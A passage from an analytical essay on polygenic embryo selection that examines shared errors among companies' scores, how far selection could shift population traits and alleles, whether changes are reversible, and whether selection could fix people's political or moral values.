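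Researchers trained models on German credit records and US census data. With some exceptions, models trained on the same people's data had more failures in common than models trained on data from different people in the same dataset, though their accuracy was about the same. The difference faded as the datasets grew. With images, however, models built on a shared general-purpose model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch.

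The results on dataset size suggest that overlap among participants may matter little when a biobank has hundreds of thousands of people. But a larger sample wouldn't remove the biobank's peculiarities, such as its unusually well-educated volunteers and narrow reasoning test.

How much this matters for embryos depends on how closely the companies' scores agree. As an invented example, suppose two companies' intelligence scores correlate at 0.4 among a couple's embryos. Given two embryos, the companies would prefer the same one about 63% of the time. If shared data raised the correlation to 0.8, also an invented figure, they would agree about 80% of the time. Agreement is welcome if both scores are right, but if it comes from a shared mistake, switching companies won't help the couple, and a second opinion may only give them false confidence.

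Some objections to monoculture don't carry over to embryos. Critics commonly object that a shared hiring algorithm can shut someone out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one. Embryos from different couples don't compete for the same places. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that problems may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. That would favour a shared embryo score only if outsiders could inspect its weights, and Herasight keeps the weights of its intelligence score secret.

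They take two objections more seriously. The first is the loss of independent information, which Kleinberg and Raghavan had described. A single algorithm can avoid much of this loss by pooling many estimates. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates performed best, narrowly ahead of separate rankings and further ahead of a ranking based on one estimate. A couple could average several companies' scores, but this would help less if the companies had made the same mistakes.

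The other objection is that people who all follow the same information may stop exploring. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people who each chose between two options with unknown average rewards and always took the one that had done better so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, everyone could abandon it and never learn of the mistake. Groups that kept their information separate were collectively more likely to identify the better option. Something similar could happen with embryos if nearly all parents rejected the same alleles, because later researchers would have few carriers to study. That danger is remote as long as most births involve no screening.

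These studies covered loans, jobs, images and text, so applying their findings to embryos is an inference. Researchers could test it by running several companies' scores on the same sets of adult siblings, then counting how often the companies ranked the same sibling first and how often they were all wrong about the same family. Frequent shared mistakes would matter more for a population than for any one couple because, unlike chance errors, they don't cancel out across many children.

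## Whether selected traits could become permanent in a population

Premise 3 of the lock-in argument is that the effects of selection build up from one generation to the next. Premise 5 is that later generations cannot or will not reverse them. Population genetics can test premise 3 and the part of premise 5 about whether later generations could reverse the effects. Daniel Benjamin, a professor at UCLA, warned in a news item from USC Dornsife that "many individual reproductive decisions, aggregated over generations, can have profound societal consequences". How profound they are depends first on how many couples use embryo selection.

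### How far the average moves

If only some couples select embryos, the average of the whole population shifts in one generation by

$$\Delta M = u \times G$$

where $u$ is the uptake, the share of births that follow screening, and $G$ is the selection gain. With an uptake of 5% and a gain of 7 IQ points, the average rises by 0.35 points. Visscher and colleagues apply the same rule to editing. If 1% of people had edits that lowered their LDL ("bad") cholesterol by five standard deviations, the population's average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations.

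Seven points is about the most that couples could gain with current scores, because it requires ten embryos per couple, selection on IQ alone and a successful first transfer. Couples with five embryos and a 50% chance of success per transfer would gain about 3 points, and at 5% uptake the population average would rise by 0.15 points. Uptake in the United States is far below 5%. If 500 of the country's 3.6 million annual births followed screening, and all of those couples chose by IQ, the average would rise by about a thousandth of a point.

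| Uptake | Rise in average IQ per generation | Rise after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 points | 3.5 points |
| 25% | 1.75 points | 17.5 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points | 35 points |
| 100% | 7 points | 70 points |

The figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumptions that the score stays accurate for ten generations, or about 300 years, and that the gains accumulate from one generation to the next. The first assumption is doubtful, but the second is much safer. Random mating puts alleles into new combinations without making any of them rarer, so if couples stopped selecting, the average would stay roughly at the level it had reached.

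Differences in family size could erode the gain. In *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering* (2010), the philosopher Russell Powell points out that richer people tend to have fewer children. If people born from selected embryos had 20% fewer children than everyone else, about a fifth of the gain would disappear in the next generation. Natural selection would also reduce the gain if a trait moved so far that it harmed health or fertility, a possibility that Visscher and colleagues include in their model of large edits.

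So premise 3 is true of the average, but at low uptake the effect builds up very slowly. Shulman and Bostrom came to a similar view in their study of embryo selection for intelligence. They predict significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and possibly large ones over several generations, according to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New Paper* (2013).

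Capalbo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that formal estimates of embryo selection's effect on populations were not yet available. The nearest published simulation may be *Future Preventive Gene Therapy of Polygenic Diseases from a Population Genetics Perspective* (Oliynyk, 2019), which models a heritable treatment that corrects disease alleles. In the simulation, correcting twice as many alleles in half the population lowered the overall risk as much as correcting the original number in everyone, once a few generations of mating had spread the changes. This agrees with the formula, in which doubling the gain makes up for halving the uptake.

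### What happens to the alleles

A 7-point rise in average IQ would be obvious in schools, but it would barely register in the gene pool. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ, all with equal effects, that the favourable allele of each makes up half of the copies in the population, and that heritability is 0.5. If each favourable copy adds $a$ points, the genetic variance is

$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times a^2 = 5{,}000\,a^2$$

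The total variance is 15², or 225, and half of that is 112.5, so $a$ is 0.15 points. Everyone has two copies of each variant. If the frequency of every favourable allele rises by $\Delta p$, average IQ therefore rises by

$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.15 \times \Delta p = 3{,}000\,\Delta p$$

A rise of 7 points requires a change in allele frequency ($\Delta p$) of 7/3,000, or 0.23 percentage points. Even if every couple in the world chose the best of ten embryos, the favourable alleles would rise from 50% to 50.23% of copies. The average child would have about 47 more of them, out of a possible 20,000, than without selection.

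The result depends on the assumptions, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the score detected only half of the variants, those would move by 0.47 points and the others would not move. If 400 variants affected the trait instead of 10,000, each would move by 1.2 points.

At 0.23 points per generation, the unfavourable alleles would take more than 200 generations, or over 6,000 years, to disappear. Average IQ would have to rise by 1,500 points, so something would stop the process long before then.

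The range of the trait could narrow much sooner. Every couple would be choosing from its highest-scoring embryos, so the children would differ from one another slightly less than before. With a score that explains 19% of the variance, the standard deviation of IQ would fall from 15 to about 14.5 in the first generation and eventually settle near 14. If couples stopped selecting, most of this narrowing would disappear within a few generations, because the shuffling of chromosomes would recreate the missing combinations of genes.

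The shift in the average matters more. If the score kept working, ten generations of universal selection would raise average IQ to 170. Today's average of 100 would then be five standard deviations below the mean, and only about one person in 3.5 million would score that low. Yet the favourable alleles would have risen only from 50% to 52.3% of copies. A once-ordinary trait could nearly disappear from a population that still had almost all the alleles that produced it.

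### Alleles that could disappear

Rare alleles with large effects are much easier to lose. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 1% and lowers IQ by 3 points per copy (both figures are invented). Nearly all carriers have one copy, so about half of their embryos inherit it. Predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a 3-point reduction is large by comparison. The embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would have the allele about a quarter of the time, instead of half.

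If every couple selected this way, the allele would become about half as common each generation. After ten generations, it would account for one in 100,000 copies of the gene. A country of 100 million people would still have about 2,000 copies of the allele, but a country of 1 million would have about 20, and chance could easily eliminate those. If only 5% of couples selected this way, the allele's frequency would fall by just 2.5% per generation.

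Selection with single-gene tests can change a population faster, though the speed depends largely on which embryos couples reject. Suppose the sickle-cell variant, which causes disease only in people with two copies, makes up 5% of the copies of its gene in a population. If couples rejected only embryos with two copies, the variant's frequency would fall to about 4.85% in one generation, because both partners would be carriers in fewer than 1% of couples. If couples also rejected embryos with one copy, almost all couples could avoid passing on the variant, and it could nearly vanish in a single generation.

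Editing could change allele frequencies just as quickly. If laboratories used it to give 5% of newborns two copies of a protective allele that previously had a frequency of 1%, the allele's frequency among newborns would rise to about 6%. If every newborn received two copies, the alternative allele would be absent from that generation.

Visscher and colleagues call fears of lost diversity mostly unfounded because tens of thousands of places in the genome contribute to the traits they studied, and large reductions in disease need only a few edits. They are right about the genome as a whole, but diversity elsewhere in the genome wouldn't help people who later needed one of the few alleles that the edits had replaced.

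Animal breeders have studied how to avoid losing rare alleles. *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles* simulated 50 generations of livestock breeding and tracked how many initially rare alleles survived. It compared the simplest strategy, breeding from the top-ranked animals, with strategies that adjust the weights of alleles or constrain their loss. A selection index for embryos could also be adjusted to preserve rare alleles, but a couple would have little reason to accept a smaller gain for their own child to preserve an allele for other people's descendants.

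### How long a lead lasts

If a family's descendants keep marrying people of average genetic IQ, the family's genetic lead in IQ halves with each generation, so a lead of 7 points falls to $7/2^g$ points after $g$ generations.

The favourable alleles spread through the population without disappearing. If everyone has two children, a 7-point lead becomes 3.5 points in each of two children and then 1.75 in each of four grandchildren, so the total remains 7. The population's average therefore keeps the whole gain even as the family loses its advantage.

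People tend to choose partners like themselves. If a selected person's partner has $m$ times their genetic lead, the children keep $(1+m)/2$ of the lead. Suppose partners' IQs correlate at 0.4 and heritability is 0.5. The partner of someone 7 points ahead through selection will be 2.8 points ahead on average, and about half of that, 1.4 points, will be genetic. So $m$ is 0.2, and the children keep 60% of the lead instead of the 50% they would keep if people paired at random.

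| Partner's genetic lead, as a share of the selected person's | Lead left after five generations without further selection | Highest lead if every generation selects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (random mating) | 0.2 points | 14 points |
| 20% | 0.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points | 28 points |
| 80% | 4.1 points | 70 points |
| 100% (closed group) | 7 points | No limit in this formula |

Ordinary assortative mating thus makes little difference, and a very large lead requires a nearly closed group. Joseph Henrich, who studies how genes and culture evolve together, likewise says in an interview with the journalist Brigida D'Agostino in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that selection won't have lasting genetic consequences unless the wealthy marry only among themselves. D'Agostino answers that a genetic class can form as long as enough people can pay to choose what others leave to chance.

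The table supports Henrich's view of families that select once or twice. But a class whose members paid for selection in every generation could keep a 14-point lead even if they married at random, as D'Agostino's answer implies. The lead would start to halve once they stopped paying. Henrich's remark is also too strong if it includes the population's average, which keeps its gain no matter who marries whom.

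*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, quotes a warning that enhancement over several generations might permanently divide humanity into genetic "haves" and "have-nots". In Live Science's *Emerging embryo selection technologies are currently little more than snake oil*, Daphne Martschenko and Sam Trejo write that unequal access could create class or racial differences in genetic risk, which might accumulate over generations.

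How long such a gap would last depends on how often people have children across the divide. For two groups of equal size, Oliynyk's mixing equation implies that the gap $D$ shrinks by

$$D_{g+1} = (1 - m)\,D_g$$

where $m$ is now the degree of mixing in each generation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete mixing. With full mixing, the gap closes in one generation. With 10% mixing, it takes between six and seven generations, or about 200 years, to halve. In one simulation, a disease was initially ten times as common in one group as in the other. With 10% mixing, it became 23% less common in the high-risk group within three generations.

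At 1% mixing, the gap would take about 2,000 years to halve. Such separation is possible, since genetic studies suggest that many Indian castes have married almost entirely within their own group for more than a thousand years. But strict marriage rules came first in that case, and embryo selection doesn't create such rules by itself.

An elite would best preserve its advantage by marrying within itself, but this would also make the population as a whole more varied. According to Visscher and colleagues, the migration of people with more education-related alleles to places with better opportunities, combined with assortative mating, can increase the variation in a population's traits by as much as 20%.

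### What it would take to go back

Some effects of reproductive choices would end almost as soon as the choices did. D'Agostino reports that the number of Danish children born with Down syndrome halved after Denmark offered all pregnant women free screening in 2004, and has stayed at about that level since. Nearly all cases result from a new error when an egg or sperm forms, so screening has hardly changed the gene pool. If parents stopped acting on the results, the births would return to their earlier level.

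China's surplus of more than 30 million men is a similar case. D'Agostino traces it to parents' preference for sons under the one-child policy. The sex ratio at birth can return to normal in one generation, but men already born will live with the imbalance. The same would apply if disease screening changed the sex ratio, another concern in the 2026 review. Female embryos have a lower risk of many of the diseases on the companies' lists, so choosing the healthiest embryo could produce too many girls.

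Polygenic traits do not return by themselves in this way, but couples could select in the opposite direction. As long as the variants remain common, the lowest-scoring of ten embryos is as far below average as the highest-scoring is above it. Selection could therefore reverse a change as fast as it produced it, given equal uptake and an equally accurate score. Ten generations at 5% uptake would raise average IQ by 3.5 points, and one generation at 50% uptake could undo that gain. Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, told D'Agostino that some cultural choices become "biologically ratcheted" into future generations. The word "ratcheted" is misleading for traits that depend on thousands of common variants, because selection can move them in either direction.

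Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt and wants parents to have a right to make genetic choices, argues more broadly that people could at least partly reverse even an extreme loss of variety in traits. Two people differ at roughly 5 to 10 million places in their DNA. He estimates that extensive editing would change a few hundred of these, and that strong selection might change the equivalent of about a thousand, though he is unsure of the second figure. Most genetic diversity would survive either method, so parents could use the same technology to recover traits that had become rare.

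The calculated changes in allele frequency support his argument for common variants. Even choosing the best of 1,000 embryos, which would gain about 15 points with the same score, would change each allele's frequency by only half a percentage point per generation. His argument is weaker for rare alleles with large effects, because a missing allele might be the only one that produces a particular trait, and millions of other genetic differences would not replace it.

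Benson-Tilsen excludes methods that build a whole genome from scratch or draw on many donors to spread a few stretches of DNA very widely. Repeated selection in a laboratory could have a similar effect if it started from few people. Ten founders have 20 copies of each stretch of DNA in total. An allele that makes up 5% of copies in the population would be missing from all 20 about 36% of the time, and one that makes up 1% would be missing 82% of the time. The founders' descendants could not recover a missing allele by selection, but they could by having children with other people. The loss would become serious only if their descendants replaced most of the population.

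Edited alleles can also be hard to remove by selection. If a person has two copies of an edited allele, all their embryos inherit at least one, so a couple who dislike the edit cannot select against it. If their child has only one copy and an unedited partner, the child can select against it a generation later, because about half of the embryos will lack the allele. If everyone in a population has two edited copies, selection cannot remove the allele.

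Powell argues that even the loss of an allele from every living person would be reversible, and proposes gene banks like the seed vault in Norway. Someone would then have to bring the allele back from storage. Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos could restore it through ordinary IVF, but sequences stored on a computer could restore it only through heritable editing.

Existing biobanks offer some protection against losing alleles. UK Biobank's 500,000 participants have a million copies of each stretch of DNA, so an allele that makes up one copy in 100,000 should appear in their data about ten times. An allele that makes up one copy in a million would be missing more than a third of the time. Alleles that are common in Uganda but absent in Britain might not appear at all.

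D'Agostino writes that reversing an edit in later generations would require another intervention and the technology, money and motivation to carry it out. Reversing a shift caused by selection on common variants would use the same technology that caused it. Whether people would be motivated to do so depends on competition and custom rather than genetics.

### Diversity as insurance

Even a reversible loss could do harm if a population needed the missing alleles quickly. *Enhancing the Species* (Gyngell, 2012) illustrates this with the peppered moth. Before the Industrial Revolution, most English peppered moths were pale, which hid them from birds when they rested on pale bark, and the few dark ones were more likely to be eaten. Making the dark moths pale would have made each of them safer. But when soot blackened the trees, the dark moths survived better and their colour spread. Without them,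 the population would have been at greater risk of extinction.

Gyngell describes a balance between exploiting what works now and exploring alternatives that might work later. The right balance differs from trait to trait. Cells already have a good way of producing energy, so variety in the genes responsible is mostly harmful. Diseases change from one generation to the next, so a population may benefit from having many kinds of immune system. He assumes most people use heritable genetic engineering, which could reduce this variety much faster than choosing among a couple's own embryos.

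Powell rejected the popular comparison with the Irish potato famine, in which a single disease destroyed fields of nearly identical plants. He argues that screening embryos cannot produce such uniformity because mutation and the shuffling of parents' genes would continue. About 70% of the differences between people's DNA have no effect on survival or reproduction, and no parent would pay to change those. Parents also disagree about what makes a good life. If one region did become more uniform, marriage with outsiders would soon restore variety.

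Powell thinks the genetic variety that matters for disease resistance is mainly in a small group of immune genes called the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), and that people could preserve it deliberately. He adds that vaccines, quarantine and clean water stop epidemics far faster than evolution does. Waiting for resistant genes to spread would mean letting everyone without them die.

Gyngell accepts that parents differ about the good life, but expects much less disagreement about what counts as a good immune system. Most would choose resistance to the diseases around them, and their children might then share a weakness to a new one. Changes to the gene *CCR5* could involve this kind of trade-off. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited it in twin girls in 2018 to try to make them resistant to HIV, but, as D'Agostino notes, the gene may help to fight severe West Nile virus. Gyngell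 also points out that someone could engineer a disease to defeat vaccines and drugs, which would weaken the argument that medicine makes genetic variety unnecessary.

Powell's objection matters for tests already on sale. Variants in the MHC strongly affect type 1 diabetes, one of the diseases that Orchid scores. If most couples rejected embryos that scored high for it, they would reduce variety in the genes he wants to protect. Preserving that variety might require limits on what parents can choose, as Gyngell says. Those limits would disadvantage particular children for the sake of a benefit that might never be needed.

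By 2025, Gyngell had co-written a paper with Visscher that called worries about lost diversity mostly unfounded. The two positions are compatible because the later paper is about diversity across the whole genome, while the earlier one is mainly about a few traits on which parents might agree.

Gyngell extends the argument to psychological traits. Extroverts report being happier on average, so parents might favour extroversion, although introverts are better at some tasks that a society needs. Parents might also prefer a child who concentrates well, although some research links creativity to difficulty in ignoring irrelevant information. He presents these as possibilities, and the evidence that mixed groups solve problems better does not show how much of the benefit depends on genetic differences. Because a very large number of genetic variants influence personality, the alleles for introversion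 would still be common even after parents had chosen extroverts for several generations. If there were then too few introverts, couples could begin selecting for them in the next generation.

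## Whether genetic selection could fix people's values

A population could become more introverted without its members changing their views. The lock-in argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that selection affects people's values. Value lock-in also requires selection to affect the values of people with power.

A value is a view about what matters, such as the belief that children owe their parents obedience. A temperament is a habitual way of feeling and behaving, such as agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) or deference to authority. An ability is something a person can do, such as solve logic puzzles. Two people with the same temperament can hold opposite values. For example, a deferential boy might become a monk in one country and a party official in another.

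Genetic differences are correlated with differences in all three. The evidence for ability includes genetic scores that predict which of two siblings will do better on a test, while the evidence for values comes mostly from twin studies.

### What twins show about attitudes

Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that differs between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should be genetic. The simplest estimate of heritability is

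$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$$

where $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins.

Psychologists have applied this method to right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. They measure it with statements such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier study in which the correlations, corrected for measurement error, were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. The formula gives a heritability of 0.56. Most earlier estimates are between 0.3 and 0.5.

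Heritability estimates for conservatism are similar. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* lists 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from a large study of twins and their relatives, and 0.56 from twins who grew up apart. The last figure is useful because parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would inflate estimates from twins raised together. According to *Political Attitude and Fertility*, twin studies of political attitudes in different cultures have found heritabilities from 0.30 to 0.64.

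Religious and political attitudes also overlap. MindBlog (2014) quotes the abstract of another study of twins who grew up apart, which measured authoritarianism, conservatism and religious fundamentalism. The best-fitting model traced all three to a single heritable factor, possibly a tendency to obey traditional authorities. If so, people inherit something closer to a temperament than to a set of specific beliefs. But LSE's *Political and religious attitudes are influenced by both environmental and genetic factors* reports that people's individual experiences also link their religious and social views, and considers whether the questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

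Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German twin families, including parents and other siblings, and found that parents passed on authoritarianism partly through their genes and partly through the home they provided. These influences tended to push a child in the same direction. The same would probably happen with embryo selection, since parents who chose an embryo for obedience would presumably also raise the child to obey.

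The age at which genes begin to matter is less clear. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study in which genes had no detectable influence on conservatism before age 20 but a clear influence afterwards, perhaps because young adults leave home and choose their own company. Kandler and colleagues expected a similar increase for authoritarianism but found no significant difference in genetic influence between twins of about 15, 21 and 27. Their questionnaire had only four items on authoritarianism, so they could have missed a small change.

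The heritability of political views also depends on how much people know about politics. *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (Kalmoe and Johnson, 2021) estimated the heritability of conservatism at 57% among American twins overall, 74% in the best-informed fifth and 29% in the less informed half. Kalmoe and Johnson conclude that people need some political knowledge before their predispositions can shape their opinions. The estimates are hard to check, because Johnson died before publication and Kalmoe could not find the files for the main analysis.

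### How far selection could move a temperament

A meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people, cited in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, attributes about 40% of the differences in personality to genes. Polygenic scores explain far less. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* tested such scores on 4,532 people of European ancestry. The scores explained 3% of the variance in agreeableness, 1% in conscientiousness, and 2% each in neuroticism, extraversion and openness to experience.

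The formula for the selection gain shows what this means for a couple with ten embryos:

| Score | Variance explained | Gain from the best of ten, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, current score | 1% | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness, current score | 3% | 0.19 |
| A personality trait, perfect score from common variants | 4.8–9.3% | 0.24–0.33 |
| Intelligence, current score | 19% | 0.47 |
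| Conservatism, perfect score | 57% | 0.82 |

The third row uses estimates from *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, which combined data from up to 1.14 million people. The last row uses Kalmoe and Johnson's overall heritability estimate without adjustment. Its result is probably too high even for a perfect score, because Kandler and colleagues found signs that authoritarianism depends partly on particular combinations of alleles, which a simple sum of allele effects captures poorly, and because like-minded partners would have embryos that differ less from one another.

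A gain of 0.19 standard deviations in agreeableness is equivalent in size to less than 3 IQ points. The 0.19 estimate comes from comparing unrelated people, so the gain among a couple's own embryos could be smaller.

Changing a person's temperament may not change their values at all. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* followed teenagers into young adulthood and found that changes in their openness to experience were unrelated to changes in their political values. Even if agreeableness caused some attitude and correlated with it at 0.2 (an illustrative figure), choosing the embryo predicted to be most agreeable out of ten would move the attitude by about 0.04 standard deviations.

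### Intelligence scores and political beliefs

Selecting for intelligence might affect political beliefs more, as an unintended side effect. *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Tobias Edwards and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. They compared 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 pairs of adopted siblings, and 35 pairs with one of each. Within families, the sibling with the higher IQ, or with higher polygenic scores for cognitive performance and education, tended to be more liberal. The polygenic scores also predicted authoritarianism, egalitarianism and religiousness.

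Only the biological pairs resemble a couple's embryos, because adopted siblings have different genetic parents. By a rough calculation, 82 pairs are enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. Edwards also warns that the variants may influence beliefs by some route other than intelligence.

In this sample, more intelligent people were less conservative on economic questions, whereas most earlier research found the opposite. The participants were Americans surveyed around 2017, and Edwards suspects that the relationship has changed over time. He adds that intelligent people once fought over the divine right of kings and the correct dress of the clergy.

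A larger Swedish study shows that the direction of a genetic effect on political views can depend on upbringing. Petrova (2026), in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*, reports on research by Rafael Ahlskog of Uppsala University, who studied fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. A higher genetic score for cognitive performance led to more left-wing economic views among twins from poorer families and more right-wing ones among twins from affluent families, with no effect on average. The pattern persisted after he accounted for the twins' own income and education as adults. Ahlskog thinks cognitive ability helps people work out which policies serve the class they grew up in.

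On social issues such as immigration and criminal justice, by contrast, higher scores went with less conservative views among both rich and poor people. Two studies from different countries therefore agree on the direction of this link, though both took place in wealthy Western democracies within a decade of each other.

For a rough estimate, suppose that a sibling whose intelligence score is one standard deviation higher is, on average, 0.1 standard deviations more socially liberal (again an illustrative figure). Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then make a child about 0.11 standard deviations more liberal on average. On an issue that divides a country evenly, about 54% of the selected people would take the liberal side. If 5% of births involved this selection, support for that side in the whole generation would rise from 50% to 50.2%.

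Culture can move opinion much further. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. That is a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations in the same units, with practically no change in the gene pool. Embryo selection would need ten generations of universal use, or about 300 years, to match it, and the score would have to keep shifting opinion in the same direction throughout. The Swedish result makes that consistency hard to believe, at least for economic views.

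### Designing the next generation's preferences

MacAskill's argument about "designing beings" concerns much stronger technology than embryo selection. In his Forethought essay, he observes that societies have changed partly because children do not inherit their parents' values exactly. He cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. He thinks moral progress may work the same way. If it does, it depends on new people forming their moral views without too much steering, and it could stop once someone can choose those views in advance.

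A dictatorship that could use genetic selection to shape people's values would have little need for secret police, because its citizens would sincerely support it. MacAskill considers this much more likely under such a dictatorship than a society like the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly dislikes the regime. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If each generation made sure that its children shared its morality, that morality would persist, including its mistakes.

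He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence and that it leads to very rapid technological progress. Most of the designed beings he has in mind are AI systems, whose makers would choose their preferences directly. He thinks sufficiently advanced technology would probably give parents similar control over biological children. Choosing one embryo out of ten gives parents far less control.

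Generational replacement also explains only part of moral change. About two fifths of American adults in 2021 were children or not yet born in 1996. Replacement alone could explain the rise in support for same-sex marriage only if practically all of these new adults supported it and practically everyone who had died opposed it, so many people must have changed their minds. A designer who wanted to stop moral change would therefore have to make adults resistant to persuasion as well as choose what newborns are inclined to believe.

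MacAskill describes how people could fix their values, though by altering their own minds rather than through genetic selection. A believer might make their faith permanent, so that no evidence could shake it. Someone might also adopt a preference for obeying a religious teacher and a second preference for keeping the first. The second preference would protect the first from change, a protection that a slightly more deferential temperament lacks.

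### Breeding loyal citizens

Rulers have a stronger motive than most parents to fix other people's values. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) is the best-known analysis of how they might do it. Caplan starts by noting that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, and asks whether this was luck. In highlights posted on Econlib (2005), he identifies succession as their weak point. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

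To last, a regime needs successors as committed as its founders. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps with succession, and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from.

Genetic selection could help with succession by supplying leaders who would stay loyal despite what they saw abroad. Besides genetic tests for party members and state-run reproduction, *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes cruder methods from the chapter, such as selective abortion and the sterilisation or murder of people who carry "anti-party" genes.

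Even the tests would work badly with present scores. Suppose a regime had a score that predicted independent-mindedness as well as the current score predicts agreeableness, and barred the higher-scoring half of the population from the party. About a third of the most independent-minded 1% of citizens would still qualify. The regime would lose half its potential talent and still need informers to identify the independent-minded people it had admitted. If the score instead explained 57% of the variance, fewer than one in 500 of the most independent-minded 1% would qualify.

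Caplan's prediction that secret sceptics would almost never reach the top therefore depends on either a far better score or the other half of his scenario, in which state orphanages raise the children. The orphanages might achieve much of this without any genetics, since Kandler and colleagues found that authoritarianism passes from parents to children through upbringing as well as genes. But upbringing alone has often failed, as in the Soviet Union, where many of the people who dismantled the system had gone to its schools.

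In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. The estimate covers every way such a government might arise and survive, so the chance of one that depends on genetic selection must be smaller.

His remedy is to keep governments away from reproduction and leave the choices to parents. But his colleague Daniel Klein writes in *Apprehensions over Designer Babies* (2015) that the technology would worry him greatly even if no government ever used or influenced it.

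### Children who approve of their own obedience

Keeping governments out of embryo selection would not stop a private sect from choosing embryos for piety and obedience. Suppose a sect did this and then taught the children that disobedience leads to eternal torment. As adults, the children say they are glad their parents made that choice. Does their approval justify it?

Asking the children is a sensible test in many cases. Most people who avoid a painful disease will be glad of it, and a law might ban any genetic choice that the resulting people would regret on average. In the sect, though, the parents' choice also shaped the judgement their children would use to assess it. If the parents had chosen embryos for independence instead, those children would probably have approved of that too, so we can't use the children's approval to decide which choice was better.

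Approval is better evidence when it does not depend on the trait the parents selected. Someone who avoids a hereditary heart disease will be glad whether they are obedient or defiant. High rates of depression or suicide among the sect's children, or the views of siblings who left, would be more informative than the children's stated opinions, because obedient people may hide their unhappiness.

A member of the sect could reply that ordinary religious upbringing has the same problem. People raised in a faith often approve of their upbringing, and few critics conclude that parents should teach their children no religion. The usual answer, from Habermas, is that a child can later reject an upbringing but not a genome. This difference matters less than it sounds with today's polygenic scores, because children selected with them would still have plenty of room to reject the sect's values.

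Suppose the sect never married outsiders and chose the most deferential of ten embryos in every generation, using a score as good as the one for agreeableness. After five generations, its members would be about 0.95 standard deviations more deferential than outsiders on average, if the gains did not shrink. About one member in six would still be less deferential than the average outsider. If those people left, the remaining members would be even more deferential on average, but the sect would lose some of its children in every generation.

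Couples outside sects also tend to have similar politics. A meta-analysis cited by Kandler and colleagues puts the correlation between partners' political values at 0.58. If heritability is 57%, the partner of someone selected for conservatism would have about a third of that person's genetic lead over the population average, and their children would keep about two thirds of it. After five generations without further selection, 13% of the lead would remain, compared with 3% if people paired at random.

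Selecting for deference also does little to make a particular belief permanent. People selected for obedience would probably follow a new leader who changed the doctrine, so selection might preserve the hierarchy better than the doctrine. That would be enough for a ruler who cares only about staying in power. The most worrying combination is therefore a deferential population with one permanent source of instruction, and embryo selection can supply only the deference.

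Some supporters of parental choice would still ban making a child so obedient that the child could not complain. Such a ban would not cover a sect that makes each generation slightly more deferential.

### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2024) have almost the reverse worry, that good values will not last unless people change their own nature. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, they reply to MacAskill's hope that concern for the distant future could become a lasting value. They accept that values can lock in, but they doubt that this one will, because people care most about themselves and those close to them, and an abstract ideal about strangers not yet born motivates them only weakly. MacAskill himself admits that he took a long time to be persuaded of it.

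Persson and Savulescu add that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill many people in a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many. People who favour their own side and have powerful weapons may therefore do enormous damage without wanting to harm anyone for its own sake. They conclude that safeguarding the future requires moral enhancement, including by biological means, to make people less partial. Savulescu declares a research grant that involves Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers, but says he personally receives no money from the company.

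The idea that embryo selection could shape values has some basis in genetics. Twin studies reviewed in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* found that altruism and trust are substantially heritable. A small shift in the average could also matter at the extremes, as it does for disease. If every child were 0.19 standard deviations more agreeable, the number of people more than three standard deviations below today's average would fall by nearly half. If only 5% of children were selected this way, that number would fall by 2% or 3%.

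However, an agreeable person may be warm and cooperative with their own group but indifferent to everyone else, and wars depend on cooperation within each side. A score for agreeableness is therefore a poor measure of the impartial concern that Persson and Savulescu want.

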